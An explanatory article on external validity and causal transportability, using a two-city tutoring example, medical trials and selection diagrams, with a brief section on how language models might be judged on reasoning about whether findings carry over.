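# Language models and external validity: judging whether a finding carries over to other people and settings

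## What it means for a finding to carry over

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds beyond the people and conditions studied. It matters whenever someone uses research to make a decision, because the people affected by the decision rarely took part in the research. A doctor may treat patients older than any in the trial, and a school board may be reading about a programme that another city ran ten years ago. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) traces the question to Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 how far an effect generalizes across populations, settings, treatments and ways of measuring.

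People now put such questions to language models too. Judging the answers takes some vocabulary, which statisticians and social scientists developed long before the models existed. Suppose city A has run a trial of a tutoring programme for pupils who are behind in reading, and the tutored pupils did better on a test at the end of the year. City B also has pupils who are behind in reading, and it has a limited budget. Its school board wants to know what the programme would do there.

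### What the trial in city A shows

City A ran a randomized trial in which chance decided which eligible pupils got a tutor, while the rest had their ordinary lessons. If parents had signed their children up instead, the tutored pupils might have had keener parents and scored higher with or without a tutor. They might also have been the pupils who stood to gain most from tutoring. Breen and Pan (2026) describe both distortions in *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*. Random assignment removes them, except for chance differences between the groups, which matter less in larger trials.

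Each pupil has two possible scores at the end of the year, one with a tutor and one without. Nobody ever sees both, so nobody can know the effect on any single pupil. The trial can estimate the average treatment effect, which is the pupils' average score if all of them had a tutor minus their average score if none did.

A study has internal validity to the extent that it correctly shows cause and effect for the people and conditions it studied, and a well-run randomized trial is about the best way to get it. But in a trial of tutoring in city A, random assignment only makes the tutored pupils resemble the untutored ones, and doesn't make either group resemble the pupils of city B.

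Differences between the two cities' pupils would hardly matter if tutoring raised every child's score by the same amount. Breen and Pan think such constant effects are likely only in some of the natural sciences, so with people it is safer to expect variation. If younger pupils gain more from a tutor than older ones do, age is an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of a treatment's effect. The average gain in city A then partly reflects how many young pupils were in the trial. If city B's struggling readers are older, their average gain will be lower, even if seven-year-olds respond identically in both cities.

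Many differences are harmless. City B's pupils may wear uniforms or live further from school, and the board can ignore this unless it changes what a tutor can achieve. Two cities can also match on every census measure yet differ in the one thing that changes the effect of tutoring. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, observe that most statistical checks of how similar two populations are do not focus on effect modifiers. Anyone who uses those checks still has to ask whether the differences they find change the effect.

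### Generalizing and transporting

The study population is the people the evidence comes from, and the target population is the people the decision is about. If city A tried the programme in some of its schools and now wants to know about all of them, it is generalizing from a sample to the population the sample came from. City B contributed no pupils to the trial, so it has to transport the result to a different population. Degtiar and Rose distinguish generalizing from transporting by whether the study population is inside the target population or at least partly outside it.

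Breen and Pan treat generalizing as a special case of transporting, and usually an easier one. City A could in principle pick its trial schools at random from the full list, and the sample would then represent the city, apart from chance differences. In practice, people refuse to take part, drop out or have gaps in their records. Breen and Pan cite a study by Sharkey and Elwert of how neighbourhoods affect children's cognitive ability over two generations. The survey they used began with 3,563 children. After requiring usable data about the child, a parent and where each had lived, Sharkey and Elwert were left with 1,556 parent-child pairs, which they warned did not represent the current US population.

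Transporting the trial's result to city B requires data on its pupils and some assumptions about them. If the assumptions hold, a transport formula combines the trial results with the data on the target population to give the effect there. The most important assumption in the tutoring case is that pupils of the same age respond alike in both cities, which city B cannot fully confirm before it hires tutors.

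### What can differ

Standard lists of what can differ between a study and its target have four entries: people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Breen and Pan use such a list and count time as part of the setting. It is worth adding separate entries for time and for the comparison (whatever the untreated group got), which the four-part list omits.

Differences in people are the most familiar kind. In 2002 a large American study, the Women's Health Initiative, linked hormone pills for menopause to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions then plummeted among women of all ages, including younger menopausal women, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Yet the women in the study were 63 on average, over a decade past the average age of menopause, as the US Department of Health and Human Services stressed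 in 2025 when it announced the removal of broad warnings from the drugs. The department was defending its own decision, and some experts thought it exaggerated the benefits, according to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*.

Setting covers what everyone in a place shares, such as its institutions, prices and local economy. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) use experiments with microcredit (small loans, mostly to poor households) in six countries to study its effect on household revenues in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where lending conditions are different. They describe each country's lending environment with nine terms, built from features such as interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Six countries are too few to separate the influence of nine terms. Enrolling more borrowers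 does not help, because it makes the estimate for each country more precise without adding countries. Boyarsky and colleagues can therefore offer a range of possible effects for Bosnia, and its width depends on what the analyst assumes.

A result can also go out of date for some of the people it once covered. Early trials showed that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, reduced deaths after a heart attack, by 23 percent according to an analysis from the late 1990s. Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* that most of those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery with a catheter. In the recent REBOOT trial, more than nine in ten patients had that procedure. Of 4,207 patients on beta-blockers, 316 died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 307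 of 4,231 patients without the drugs, according to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction*. REBOOT did not include patients whose hearts pumped weakly, and Cosentino and colleagues regard the survival benefit for those patients as undisputed.

Whether a finding carries over also depends on the version of the treatment. In rural India, mobile clinics gave parents a kilogram of lentils each time they brought a child for vaccination, and a set of metal plates once the child had completed the schedule. Full immunization reached 39 percent in the communities around those clinics, against 6 percent in the comparison communities. Bates and Glennerster (2017), in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, doubt that lentils would attract parents everywhere. They describe electronic payments as an option in Karachi and fortified food as an option in Sierra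 Leone. The Indian trial did not test either of these versions.

Readers can easily forget the comparison group, since write-ups tend to focus on the treatment. In the Family Nurse Partnership, nurses visit first-time mothers at home up to 64 times. Children did better in three American trials of the programme, and mothers did better in some respects, but an English trial found no effect on any of its four primary outcomes, according to *Effects of the Family Nurse Partnership on all eligible mothers*. One possible reason is the care available to mothers who had no family nurse. In the American trials they got little more than clinic appointments, screening, referrals and free transport. In England they had free health care and many other services. In *What is usual care for teenagers expecting their first child in England?*, Robling, Cannings-John and colleagues (2018) counted 161 separate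 services across the 18 trial sites and suggested that this abundance may have limited what extra visits could add.

Two studies of "reading" can also measure different things, since one may use a test written by the programme's designers and the other a test that the state gives to everybody. Wolf and Harbatkin analysed studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government register of education research, and found larger average effects on tests whose makers potentially had a stake in the programme than on independent ones. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* put a similar gap, across 30 studies, at 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and education researchers use it to put different tests on one scale.) If city B is judged by its results on the state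 test, a gain on the designers' own test is weak evidence that the programme will improve those results.

### Wrong in either direction

American schools have faced something close to city B's problem. Reviews of randomized trials had put the benefit of tutoring at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, roughly what pupils in the upper elementary grades learn in reading in a school year. Policymakers expanded tutoring after the pandemic partly because of those figures. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 trials in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* and found an average benefit of 0.42. They then kept only the trials that resembled what school districts were planning, namely larger American programmes with independent standardized tests. The average fell to 0.21 for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and to 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more.

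Several of the differences listed above seem to contribute. Larger programmes had more pupils per tutor and gave each pupil less tutoring, so they were a different version of the treatment. Kraft and colleagues also suspect that expansion brings in pupils who benefit somewhat less, and they find signs that the tutoring is delivered less well. Kraft, who had called for the expansion, later told The Hechinger Report that he had given less attention to whether the earlier programmes were applicable to tutoring at scale.

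The opposite mistake is to discard evidence because it comes from somewhere else. Bates and Glennerster argue against relying only on local evidence, and one of their examples is again tutoring. Researchers in Chicago wanted to help high school boys who had fallen years behind in mathematics. They drew on non-randomized studies from Texas and randomized trials from Kenya and India, two places very different from Chicago. In all three places, teachers kept to the official curriculum while some of their pupils were years behind it. Teaching pupils at their actual level had worked in Kenya and India, and the tutored boys in Chicago made large gains.

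Places that look alike can differ in ways that affect whether a finding carries over. Rwanda's government asked about a Kenyan programme that showed pupils a ten-minute video and statistics on the higher rates of HIV among older men. In Kenya the number of girls who became pregnant by an older man had fallen by more than 60 percent. Two weeks of data collection in Rwanda showed that most teenage girls there already knew that older men were the riskier partners. They also greatly overestimated how many men of any age had HIV. The rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 percent, against 28 percent in the Kenyan district. Accurate figures might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer to the girls. J-PAL, the research centre where Bates and Glennerster worked, did not recommend the programme. Bates and Glennerster concede that it might have worked in Rwanda, since nobody tested it there.

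### Language models and the parts of the skill

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. Prompting steers a model through the text it receives, which may include documents and advice on how to reason as well as the question, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on chosen examples.

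Researchers measure a skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually against an answer key. When the answers are a paragraph or longer, a second model often grades them. The researchers then have to check the grader too, since it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

Working out what city A's trial means for city B involves several tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the next:

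1. Keep the scope. The trial showed that tutoring raised reading scores among struggling pupils in city A. A summary that reads "tutoring raises reading scores" has already lost the pupils and the place. Stating a finding more broadly than the evidence supports is overgeneralization.
2. Match the evidence to the target. This means comparing the pupils, the tutors, the ordinary lessons and the test in the two cities, and picking out the differences that could change the effect. Medicine has formal rules for rating such mismatches, under the name of indirectness.
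3. Calculate. Given suitable data from both cities, the model should work out the effect in city B, or recognise that the data cannot settle it.
4. Predict. City B may have to decide before anyone has suitable data, and then it needs a forecast.

At any of these points a model can carry over too much, for instance by assuming that city B will see the same gain as city A. It can also fail to apply a finding that does hold in the new setting. A model that answered every question with a warning that results may differ elsewhere would never overgeneralize, but the school board would learn nothing from it. That model would still get a perfect score on a benchmark that contained only findings that don't carry over.

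## How causal graphs decide whether a result can be transported

Researchers, too, tend to answer questions about external validity with warnings. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers mostly list "threats", or ways that carrying a result over can go wrong, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify carrying it over. They suspect that this is partly self-protection, since citing a threat looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack. In their own theory, they state such assumptions precisely enough for a computer to work out what follows from them.

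### Watching and intervening

The theory starts from a causal graph, a drawing with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the graph. In the tutoring case, arrows run from tutoring and from age to the end-of-year score. Outside a trial there may also be an arrow from age to tutoring, if parents of older pupils are quicker to look for a tutor. A dashed, two-headed arc between two variables means they share an unmeasured cause, such as keen parents. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, for example that school uniforms have no direct effect on reading scores.

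Pearl's notation distinguishes what people observe from what would happen if they intervened. `P(y | x)` is the probability of outcome y among those who have treatment x. `P(y | do(x))` is the probability of y if someone gave x to everybody. On the graph, the do-operator deletes all arrows into the treatment, fixes the treatment at x, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Random assignment does much the same in practice.

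The two probabilities can favor different treatments. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40 percent of patients, and treatment 1 only the youngest 30 percent. The clinic's records will show a recovery rate of 37.5 percent on treatment 1 and zero on treatment 0, because everyone who received treatment 0 was too old for either treatment to work. Yet treatment 0 is better, since it would cure 40 percent of patients if everyone took it, compared with 30 percent for treatment 1.

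### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim compare two populations using a selection diagram, which is a single causal graph for both populations with added selection nodes, usually drawn as small squares labelled S. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the populations. If no selection node points to a variable, the analyst is claiming that its mechanism, including unmeasured background factors, is the same in both.

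Suppose the analyst draws a single selection node for the two cities, pointing at age. This means the cities' struggling readers may differ in age, but pupils of the same age would score alike in both cities, with or without a tutor. Adding a selection node at tutoring would do no harm. Parents in city B may hire tutors more often, but the do-operator removes whatever normally decides who has a tutor, so this difference does not affect what tutoring achieves.

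A result can be transported using a set of variables Z if Z and the treatment together block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome once the arrows into the treatment are removed. *External Validity* calls such a set S-admissible. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks the paths that run through it. However, if two arrows on a path both point into the variable, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens it. For example, you can't learn anything about one coin toss from the result of another. But if you know that at least one of the two coins landed tails, and you see that the first landed heads, you know the second landed tails.

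In the tutoring diagram the only path left runs from the selection node through age to the score, and age blocks it. The formula then takes three steps, with a star marking city B:

1. Split the outcome in city B by age: `P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))`.
2. Age is S-admissible, so city A's age-specific results hold in city B, and `P(y | do(x), z)` can replace `P*(y | do(x), z)`.
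3. Tutoring cannot change anyone's age, so `P*(z | do(x))` is simply `P*(z)`.

This gives the transport formula:

`P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)`

The first factor comes from city A's trial and the second from city B's school register, so nobody in city B needs to have had a tutor. Demographers have used this calculation, which they call standardization, for over a century. The theory adds the conditions under which it is correct.

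Suppose older pupils gain 10 points from a tutor and younger pupils gain 2. In city A, 70 percent of the pupils are younger, so the average effect is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. In city B, only 40 percent are younger, so the average effect is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points. If a board in city B used city A's estimate unchanged, it would underestimate the programme's effect by more than a third.

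The percentages have to describe the struggling readers who would get a tutor, not the whole school population. If the gain depends on two characteristics, such as age and home language, the board needs to know how many pupils have each combination, but Breen and Pan note that data on the target population may contain only separate totals, or even just averages. If only the gains carry over within each age group, and the scores themselves do not, it also matters whether the board measures gains in points or in percent, and that choice is disputed.

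### Four cases that sound alike

A consultant might tell the board that the two cities differ in some factor related to pupils' scores. That description fits at least four situations, and each needs a different calculation. In the example just worked through, the factor is age, an effect modifier, so the board should reweight by age.

Now suppose that neither city recorded ages, but both recorded which pupils hold a swimming certificate. In city A, all the older pupils have one and none of the younger pupils do, so the trial shows a gain of 10 points for the 30 percent with a certificate and 2 points for the rest. In city B, 60 percent have a certificate, and reweighting by certificates gives 6.8 again. But city B's pupils may be the same ages as city A's and have learned to swim earlier. Swimming doesn't affect reading, so the true effect in city B would then be 4.4, and the board should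 use the trial's figure unadjusted. *External Validity* gives the same kind of example, with language skills as a proxy for age in Los Angeles and New York. In the diagram, the selection node and age now both have arrows pointing at the certificate. The path between them through the certificate is closed until pupils are sorted by certificate, which opens it and makes the reweighted figure wrong.

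A third possibility is that the variable lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose tutoring works partly by getting pupils to read at home. In city A's trial, tutored pupils who read at home averaged 64 points and tutored pupils who did not averaged 54. The untutored averaged 60 and 50. Tutoring raised the share who read at home from 20 to 70 percent, so the average went from 52 to 61, an effect of 9 points. In city B, where fewer homes have books, tutoring raises the share only from 20 to 40 percent. The average there goes from 52 to 58, an effect of 6. The formula for this case weights by how common home reading is at each level of treatment:

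`P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)`

The age formula would give 4 points here, whatever the share of home readers in city B, because it uses the same share for tutored and untutored pupils. It therefore leaves out all the benefit that comes from reading at home.

This calculation requires more than the one with age. City B must have some pupils who already have comparable tutors, and those pupils must not be more likely to read at home for any other reason. If they are, *External Validity* suggests a second trial in the target population to measure only the intermediate step, though a trial costs more than observation. There must also be no hidden cause of both home reading and test scores. A pupil's keenness is an obvious candidate, and it would invalidate the calculation because its arrow and the selection node's arrow would both point to home reading. I would not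 expect this assumption to hold for real pupils.

The last possibility is that the selection node points at the score itself, meaning that tutoring may affect test scores differently in City B, in some unknown way. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that no formula can calculate the effect in City B from the available data here if a hidden factor influences both who gets tutoring and how they score. Their proof constructs two models that produce the same available data but different effects in City B.

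The proof can be illustrated with pupils, half of whom, in each city, would choose a tutor if left alone. In city A, pupils pass the test only if they get the opposite of what they would have chosen, so everyone fails under free choice and half of each group passes in a randomized trial. In city B, everyone passes under free choice. Pupils there may pass with or without a tutor, in which case all of them will pass if the board gives everyone a tutor. Or they may pass only if they get what they would have chosen, in which case half will pass. Both explanations fit city A's trial and everything observed in either city. The proof only requires that both be possible, even if they are absurd as accounts of schooling.

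Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect in the target population even when the graph has a selection node at the outcome. If nothing that affects scores had also influenced who has a tutor in city B today, the board could estimate the effect by comparing its own tutored and untutored pupils, without using data from city A.

### Why the data cannot choose the diagram

The board's tables for age and swimming certificates were identical. Both showed a gain of 2 points in one group and 10 in the other, with the groups split 70–30 in city A and 40–60 in city B. Yet the right answer was 6.8 points for age and 4.4 for certificates. A larger sample would not help, because the two cases differ in how city B's pupils came to have more certificates, which the table doesn't record.

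Equal certificate rates in the two cities don't help either. Suppose 60 percent of city B's pupils are older, but only half of them have learned to swim. Then 30 percent hold a certificate, just as in city A, and the effect is still 6.8. Park and Lee warn more generally that equal distributions of an observed variable do not establish that its mechanism is the same.

A diagram with missing arrows may imply that certain variables are unrelated once others are held fixed. Analysts can test this in data, and a relationship between those variables would be evidence against the diagram. But observational data generally fit more than one diagram, so someone who knows the two cities has to choose among those that remain.

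### An algorithm for the verdict

With three or four variables, an analyst can find a blocking set by eye. Larger diagrams may need a formula that combines several quantities from each population. *External Validity* gives an example whose formula uses two quantities from the trial and two from the target population, and omits two of the diagram's variables. Researchers who derive such a formula before collecting data know which variables they don't need to measure.

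For any selection diagram, Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm decides whether a result can be transported. It first discards variables that cannot influence the outcome. It then splits the rest of the graph into clusters whose members share hidden causes, so that it can answer a smaller question about each cluster. If the selection nodes have no open path to a cluster, the trial result applies directly. Otherwise, observations from the target population may be enough by themselves. If every question can be answered, the algorithm multiplies and sums the answers into a transport formula. If any cannot, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. The smallest s-hedge is the diagram for the pupils who pass or fail depending on what they would have chosen.

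The algorithm is sound, which means that every formula it returns is correct given the diagram. It is also complete: when it returns no formula, none exists. An earlier procedure by Pearl and Bareinboim lacked this second property, so its failure might only have meant that the procedure was too weak. When sID fails, there really are two models that fit the diagram and all the data but give different effects in the target population. (Since the verdict follows mechanically from the diagram, researchers can also use such diagrams to generate test questions.)

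A negative verdict means that a trial in city A and observations in city B cannot determine tutoring's effect in city B under the assumptions in the diagram. Tutoring may still work in city B, and its effect there may even be the same as in city A. Further assumptions might make the result transportable. The theory allows every variable to change the effect of every other, and *External Validity* notes that analysts can transport more results if they are willing to rule some of this out, for example by assuming that certain effects simply add up.

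### Weighting the trial to look like the target

Epidemiologists often do the same calculation without drawing a graph. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists five conditions for it. Three concern the trial itself, and a well-run trial of a well-defined treatment should meet them. The other two concern extending the result to the target population.

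One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which requires that people with the same measured characteristics have the same average outcome under each treatment, whether or not they are in the trial. In the two-city example, eight-year-olds in one city would have the same average score as those in the other if all had tutors, and likewise if none did. This assumption serves the same purpose as S-admissibility, and Dahabreh and colleagues call it strong and untestable.

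The other condition is overlap, which requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. If city B has twelve-year-olds and the trial enrolled nobody over ten, there are no results from twelve-year-olds to give more weight to. Read literally, the condition would rule out transport between cities, since no child in city B could have joined city A's trial. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) does treat transport to a separate population as a breach of overlap. Dahabreh and colleagues require overlap only for the characteristics that exchangeability depends on, so city A's trial can still inform city B if where a child lives makes no difference once age is known.

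When both conditions hold, the analyst can weight each trial participant by the inverse of the odds of being in the trial. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) describes combining the trial and target data in one file, estimating each person's probability of belonging to the trial, and converting that probability into a weight. With 1,000 pupils from each city, the file holds 700 younger pupils from the trial and 400 from city B, so each younger trial pupil gets a weight of 400/700, or about 0.57. It also holds 300 older pupils from the trial and 600 from city B, so each older trial pupil gets a weight of 2. After weighting, the trial has the equivalent of 400 younger and 600 older pupils, and its average effect is 6.8 points, as before. The paper advises against weighting the tutored and untutored groups separately, since that can upset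 the balance between them on characteristics missing from the target data.

Large weights make the estimate less stable. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated a trial of about 200 people within a cohort of 2,000, in which a strong effect modifier also influenced who took part. Weighting removed over nine-tenths of the error in the unweighted trial result, but the weighted estimate had about 15 times the variance of one from a method that models the outcome in the trial data and then predicts it for people outside the trial. Methods that combine weighting with an outcome model fell in between, and in large samples they give the right answer if either the model behind the weights or the outcome model is correct.

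Dahabreh and colleagues also tried the methods on a trial of heart surgery in which 780 eligible patients had agreed to randomization and 1,319 had declined. Among participants, 17.4 percent of those assigned to surgery died within ten years, against 20.4 percent of those assigned to drugs alone, a difference of 3.0 points. After participants were weighted to resemble the patients who had declined, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 7.8 points fewer deaths with surgery to 4.2 points more. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the benefit differed between participants and those who declined. The two groups were similar on the measured characteristics, so there was little difference for the weighting to correct.

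### Several sources, and ranges instead of single answers

Later work goes beyond one trial and one target. City A may resemble city B in how tutoring affects home reading, while a third city may resemble city B in how home reading affects scores. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives an example in which the effect in the target can be determined from two source populations together but not from either alone. Statisticians have also extended the weighting methods to several trials. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) used data from HALT-C, a hepatitis C trial, to imitate a set of trials and a separate target population. The transported estimates were close to the benchmark from the target, which suggests but does not prove that the assumptions roughly held.

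When the data and the diagram do not determine a single answer, they may still determine a range. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, consider every model that fits both and look for the worst case. They apply this to the error rate of a prediction program in a new setting. Park and Lee bound the effects of actions in a similar way and use the bounds to discard options that cannot be the best. If even the bottom of the range justifies the cost of tutoring, a school board does not need the exact figure. Enrolling more pupils in city A would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from what the board does not know about city B.

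Another approach is to calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that at any given age, average scores in city B may differ from those in city A by up to d points, both with and without a tutor. The effect in city B then lies between 6.8 − 2d and 6.8 + 2d, so tutoring could lower scores there only if d exceeded 3.4 points. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) derives bounds of this kind and puts the tipping point at half the estimated effect. People who know the schools would have to judge whether a gap of 3.4 points is plausible.

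*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) also covers the case where there are no data from the target population, so even a valid transport formula can't be evaluated because `P*(z)` is unknown. The method assumes a limit on how far the mechanisms have shifted and uses it to produce an interval. In the paper's tests, the intervals contained the true value when the assumed limit was large enough to cover the actual shift.

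### Where the diagram comes from

These results hold only if the diagram is right. *External Validity* assumes that the analyst knows, at least qualitatively, where the two populations may differ, and acknowledges that this knowledge may be only partly available. An analyst who knows nothing can point a selection node at every variable, but then the trial in city A is of no use to city B. If the analyst carelessly leaves selection nodes out, the algorithm will produce a formula for almost any result and report it as valid.

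The missing knowledge can be very specific. To transport the Kenyan result on HIV and older men to Rwanda, an analyst would have needed a selection node for girls' existing beliefs about HIV, and the Kenyan data could not have shown what Rwandan girls believed.

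## How much effects vary, and on which scale

The tutoring calculations carried over pupils' scores within each age group, but doctors usually have less information. They estimate a patient's baseline risk (the risk without treatment) and apply a published effect size to it. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that this gives the right answer only if the effect is the same for that patient's group as for the people in the trial. Whether the effect is the same depends on how the doctor measures it.

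### One trial, four predictions

Suppose 20 percent of the untreated patients in a trial have a heart attack within five years, against 15 percent of the treated patients. The risk ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. The risk difference is 5 percentage points, so doctors treat 20 people for each heart attack they prevent. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.176, which gives an odds ratio of 0.71. The survival ratio compares the proportions of patients who avoid the event, fatal or not, and is 85/80, or 1.06.

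All four figures describe the same trial correctly. They give different predictions for patients whose baseline risk is not 20 percent:

| Measure held constant | Value in the trial | Treated risk if baseline is 4% | Treated risk if baseline is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.75 | 3% | 45% |
| Risk difference | −5 points | −1% (impossible) | 55% |
| Odds ratio | 0.71 | 2.9% | 51% |
| Survival ratio | 1.06 | −2% (impossible) | 57.5% |

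For the low-risk patients, the risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal, because odds and probabilities are almost the same when an event is rare. If the risk ratio is constant, doctors would have to treat 100 of these patients to prevent one heart attack, five times as many as in the trial. For the high-risk patients, they would have to treat 7 if the risk ratio is constant, 12 if the odds ratio is constant, and 40 if the survival ratio is constant.

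*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows the same dependence in real data on blood pressure drugs and strokes over five years. Without treatment, 1.5 percent of one group and 20 percent of another had a stroke. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, yet doctors would have to treat 167 people in the first group to prevent one stroke, and only 13 in the second. Blood pressure is therefore an effect modifier on the risk difference scale but not on the risk ratio scale. When baseline risks differ and the treatment has any effect, those two measures cannot both stay constant.

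The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in every subgroup, even without confounding. In an invented example from Colnet and colleagues, a drug multiplies the odds of an outcome by about 6 among women and about 6 among men, but by only 3.9 in the two groups together. Because of this arithmetic, the population's odds ratio can change with the share of women even though sex doesn't modify the effect on that scale. *Marginal and conditional summary measures* (2025) warns more generally that characteristics not normally called effect modifiers can still change a population-level effect.

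Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference for carrying results over to another population. It requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, whereas other measures generally require adjusting for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the populations. For yes-or-no outcomes, though, their result holds only at some baseline risks, because no treatment can lower a 4 percent risk by 5 percentage points.

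*Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) observes that switching measures changes how much of the difference between populations appears in the baseline risk and how much in the treatment effect, without removing the difference. Anyone making a prediction for the target population therefore needs to get both right.

### Choosing the measure from the mechanism

Huitfeldt and colleagues think that knowing how a treatment works is often enough to decide which measure to hold constant. They revive a rule proposed in 1958 by Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, which uses the risk ratio for treatments that lower a risk and the survival ratio for treatments that raise one.

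Penicillin gives a few patients anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Suppose that some people carry genes that make them react to it, and call this a switch. Patients can also have anaphylaxis for unrelated reasons, such as a bee sting. Someone on penicillin escapes only if no other cause strikes and the switch is absent. If the switch is equally common among people who are prone to other reactions and people who aren't, then:

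`chance of escaping on penicillin = chance of escaping without it × share of people who lack the switch`

The survival ratio is the share of people who lack the switch, so it will be the same in a population with many more bee stings, as long as the genes are equally common there.

Penicillin also prevents rheumatic fever, a complication of some throat infections. Suppose it does so whenever the bacteria are susceptible. A treated patient then gets rheumatic fever only if the infection would have caused it without treatment and the strain is resistant. This time the risk ratio is the stable measure, and it equals the share of resistant strains.

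The opposite rule would require very strange biology. The risk ratio would be stable when penicillin causes anaphylaxis only if some people had a gene that protected them from every kind of anaphylaxis for as long as they avoided penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues also prove that no switch of this sort makes the odds ratio stable, unless the analyst has adjusted for so much that every other measure is stable too.

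The choice of scale can matter a great deal for rare harms. A study in Israel found that Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1 percent would predict a risk of 3.2 percent after vaccination. A doctor who applied the survival ratio from the same study would predict 1.0027 percent. The added risk is about 800 times larger in the first prediction, which is enough to change the advice.

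The argument assumes that the treatment never works in the opposite direction for anyone and that the switch is unrelated to the patient's other risks. People prone to myocarditis may well be more likely to react to the vaccine, in which case 1.0027 percent is too low. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their case as purely theoretical. They cite earlier evidence that risk ratios are fairly stable for treatments that lower a risk, but nobody had yet tested the survival ratio in the same way for treatments that raise one. They also don't apply the rule for beneficial treatments to deaths from all causes, because no drug protects against everything that can kill a patient.

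### Do selection diagrams miss this?

Huitfeldt had made the same argument in earlier papers, as a criticism of selection diagrams. Cinelli and Pearl replied in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (2020), using Huitfeldt's example of an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5 percent of the people assigned to play died during the trial, compared with 1 percent of the others. New York's death rate without the game is 5 percent, and the problem is to predict what it would be if the mayor forced everyone to play.

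A simple selection diagram has an arrow from playing to death and a selection node at death, because the two cities' death rates differ. Under this diagram, the Los Angeles result cannot be transported. But knowing how a revolver works is enough to predict the result in New York. The game kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have lived, so the death rate in New York would be 5 percent plus a sixth of 95 percent, or 20.8 percent. A constant survival ratio gives this prediction, whereas a constant risk ratio would give 87.5 percent and a constant odds ratio 52.5 percent.

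Cinelli and Pearl agree that 20.8 percent is right, and they derive it from a more detailed diagram. They split the causes of death into poor health and bad luck with the revolver, and point the selection node at health alone. Then they add an equation in which a person dies if their health fails, or if they play and are unlucky. Given whether someone would have died without playing, whether they would die if they played does not depend on their city. The one-in-six figure from Los Angeles can therefore be used in New York.

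This result depends on the equation, because an ordinary causal graph shows which variables affect an outcome but not how they combine. Similarly, Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2021) argue in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* that standard graphs cannot show whether two causes interact on a given scale. So Huitfeldt was right that a selection diagram alone leaves out something people know about revolvers and drugs. Cinelli and Pearl show that a structural causal model, which is a graph plus equations, can include this knowledge. Huitfeldt and colleagues use a version of Cinelli and Pearl's graphs in an appendix to their 2021 paper.

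The formal version lets the analyst drop the assumption that the game never saves anyone. The answer for New York then widens to between 16.8 and 20.8 percent, and the policy is still clearly lethal. With a second trial, the analyst can estimate how often the game saves people instead of assuming it never does. Suppose that in Chicago 25 percent of players and 10 percent of non-players died. The two trials give two equations with two unknowns, the chance that the game kills someone who would have lived and the chance that it saves someone who would have died. The solutions are one in six and zero. If 5 percent of Chicago's non-players had died instead, one solution would have been a negative probability, showing that the same mechanism could not be at work in both cities.

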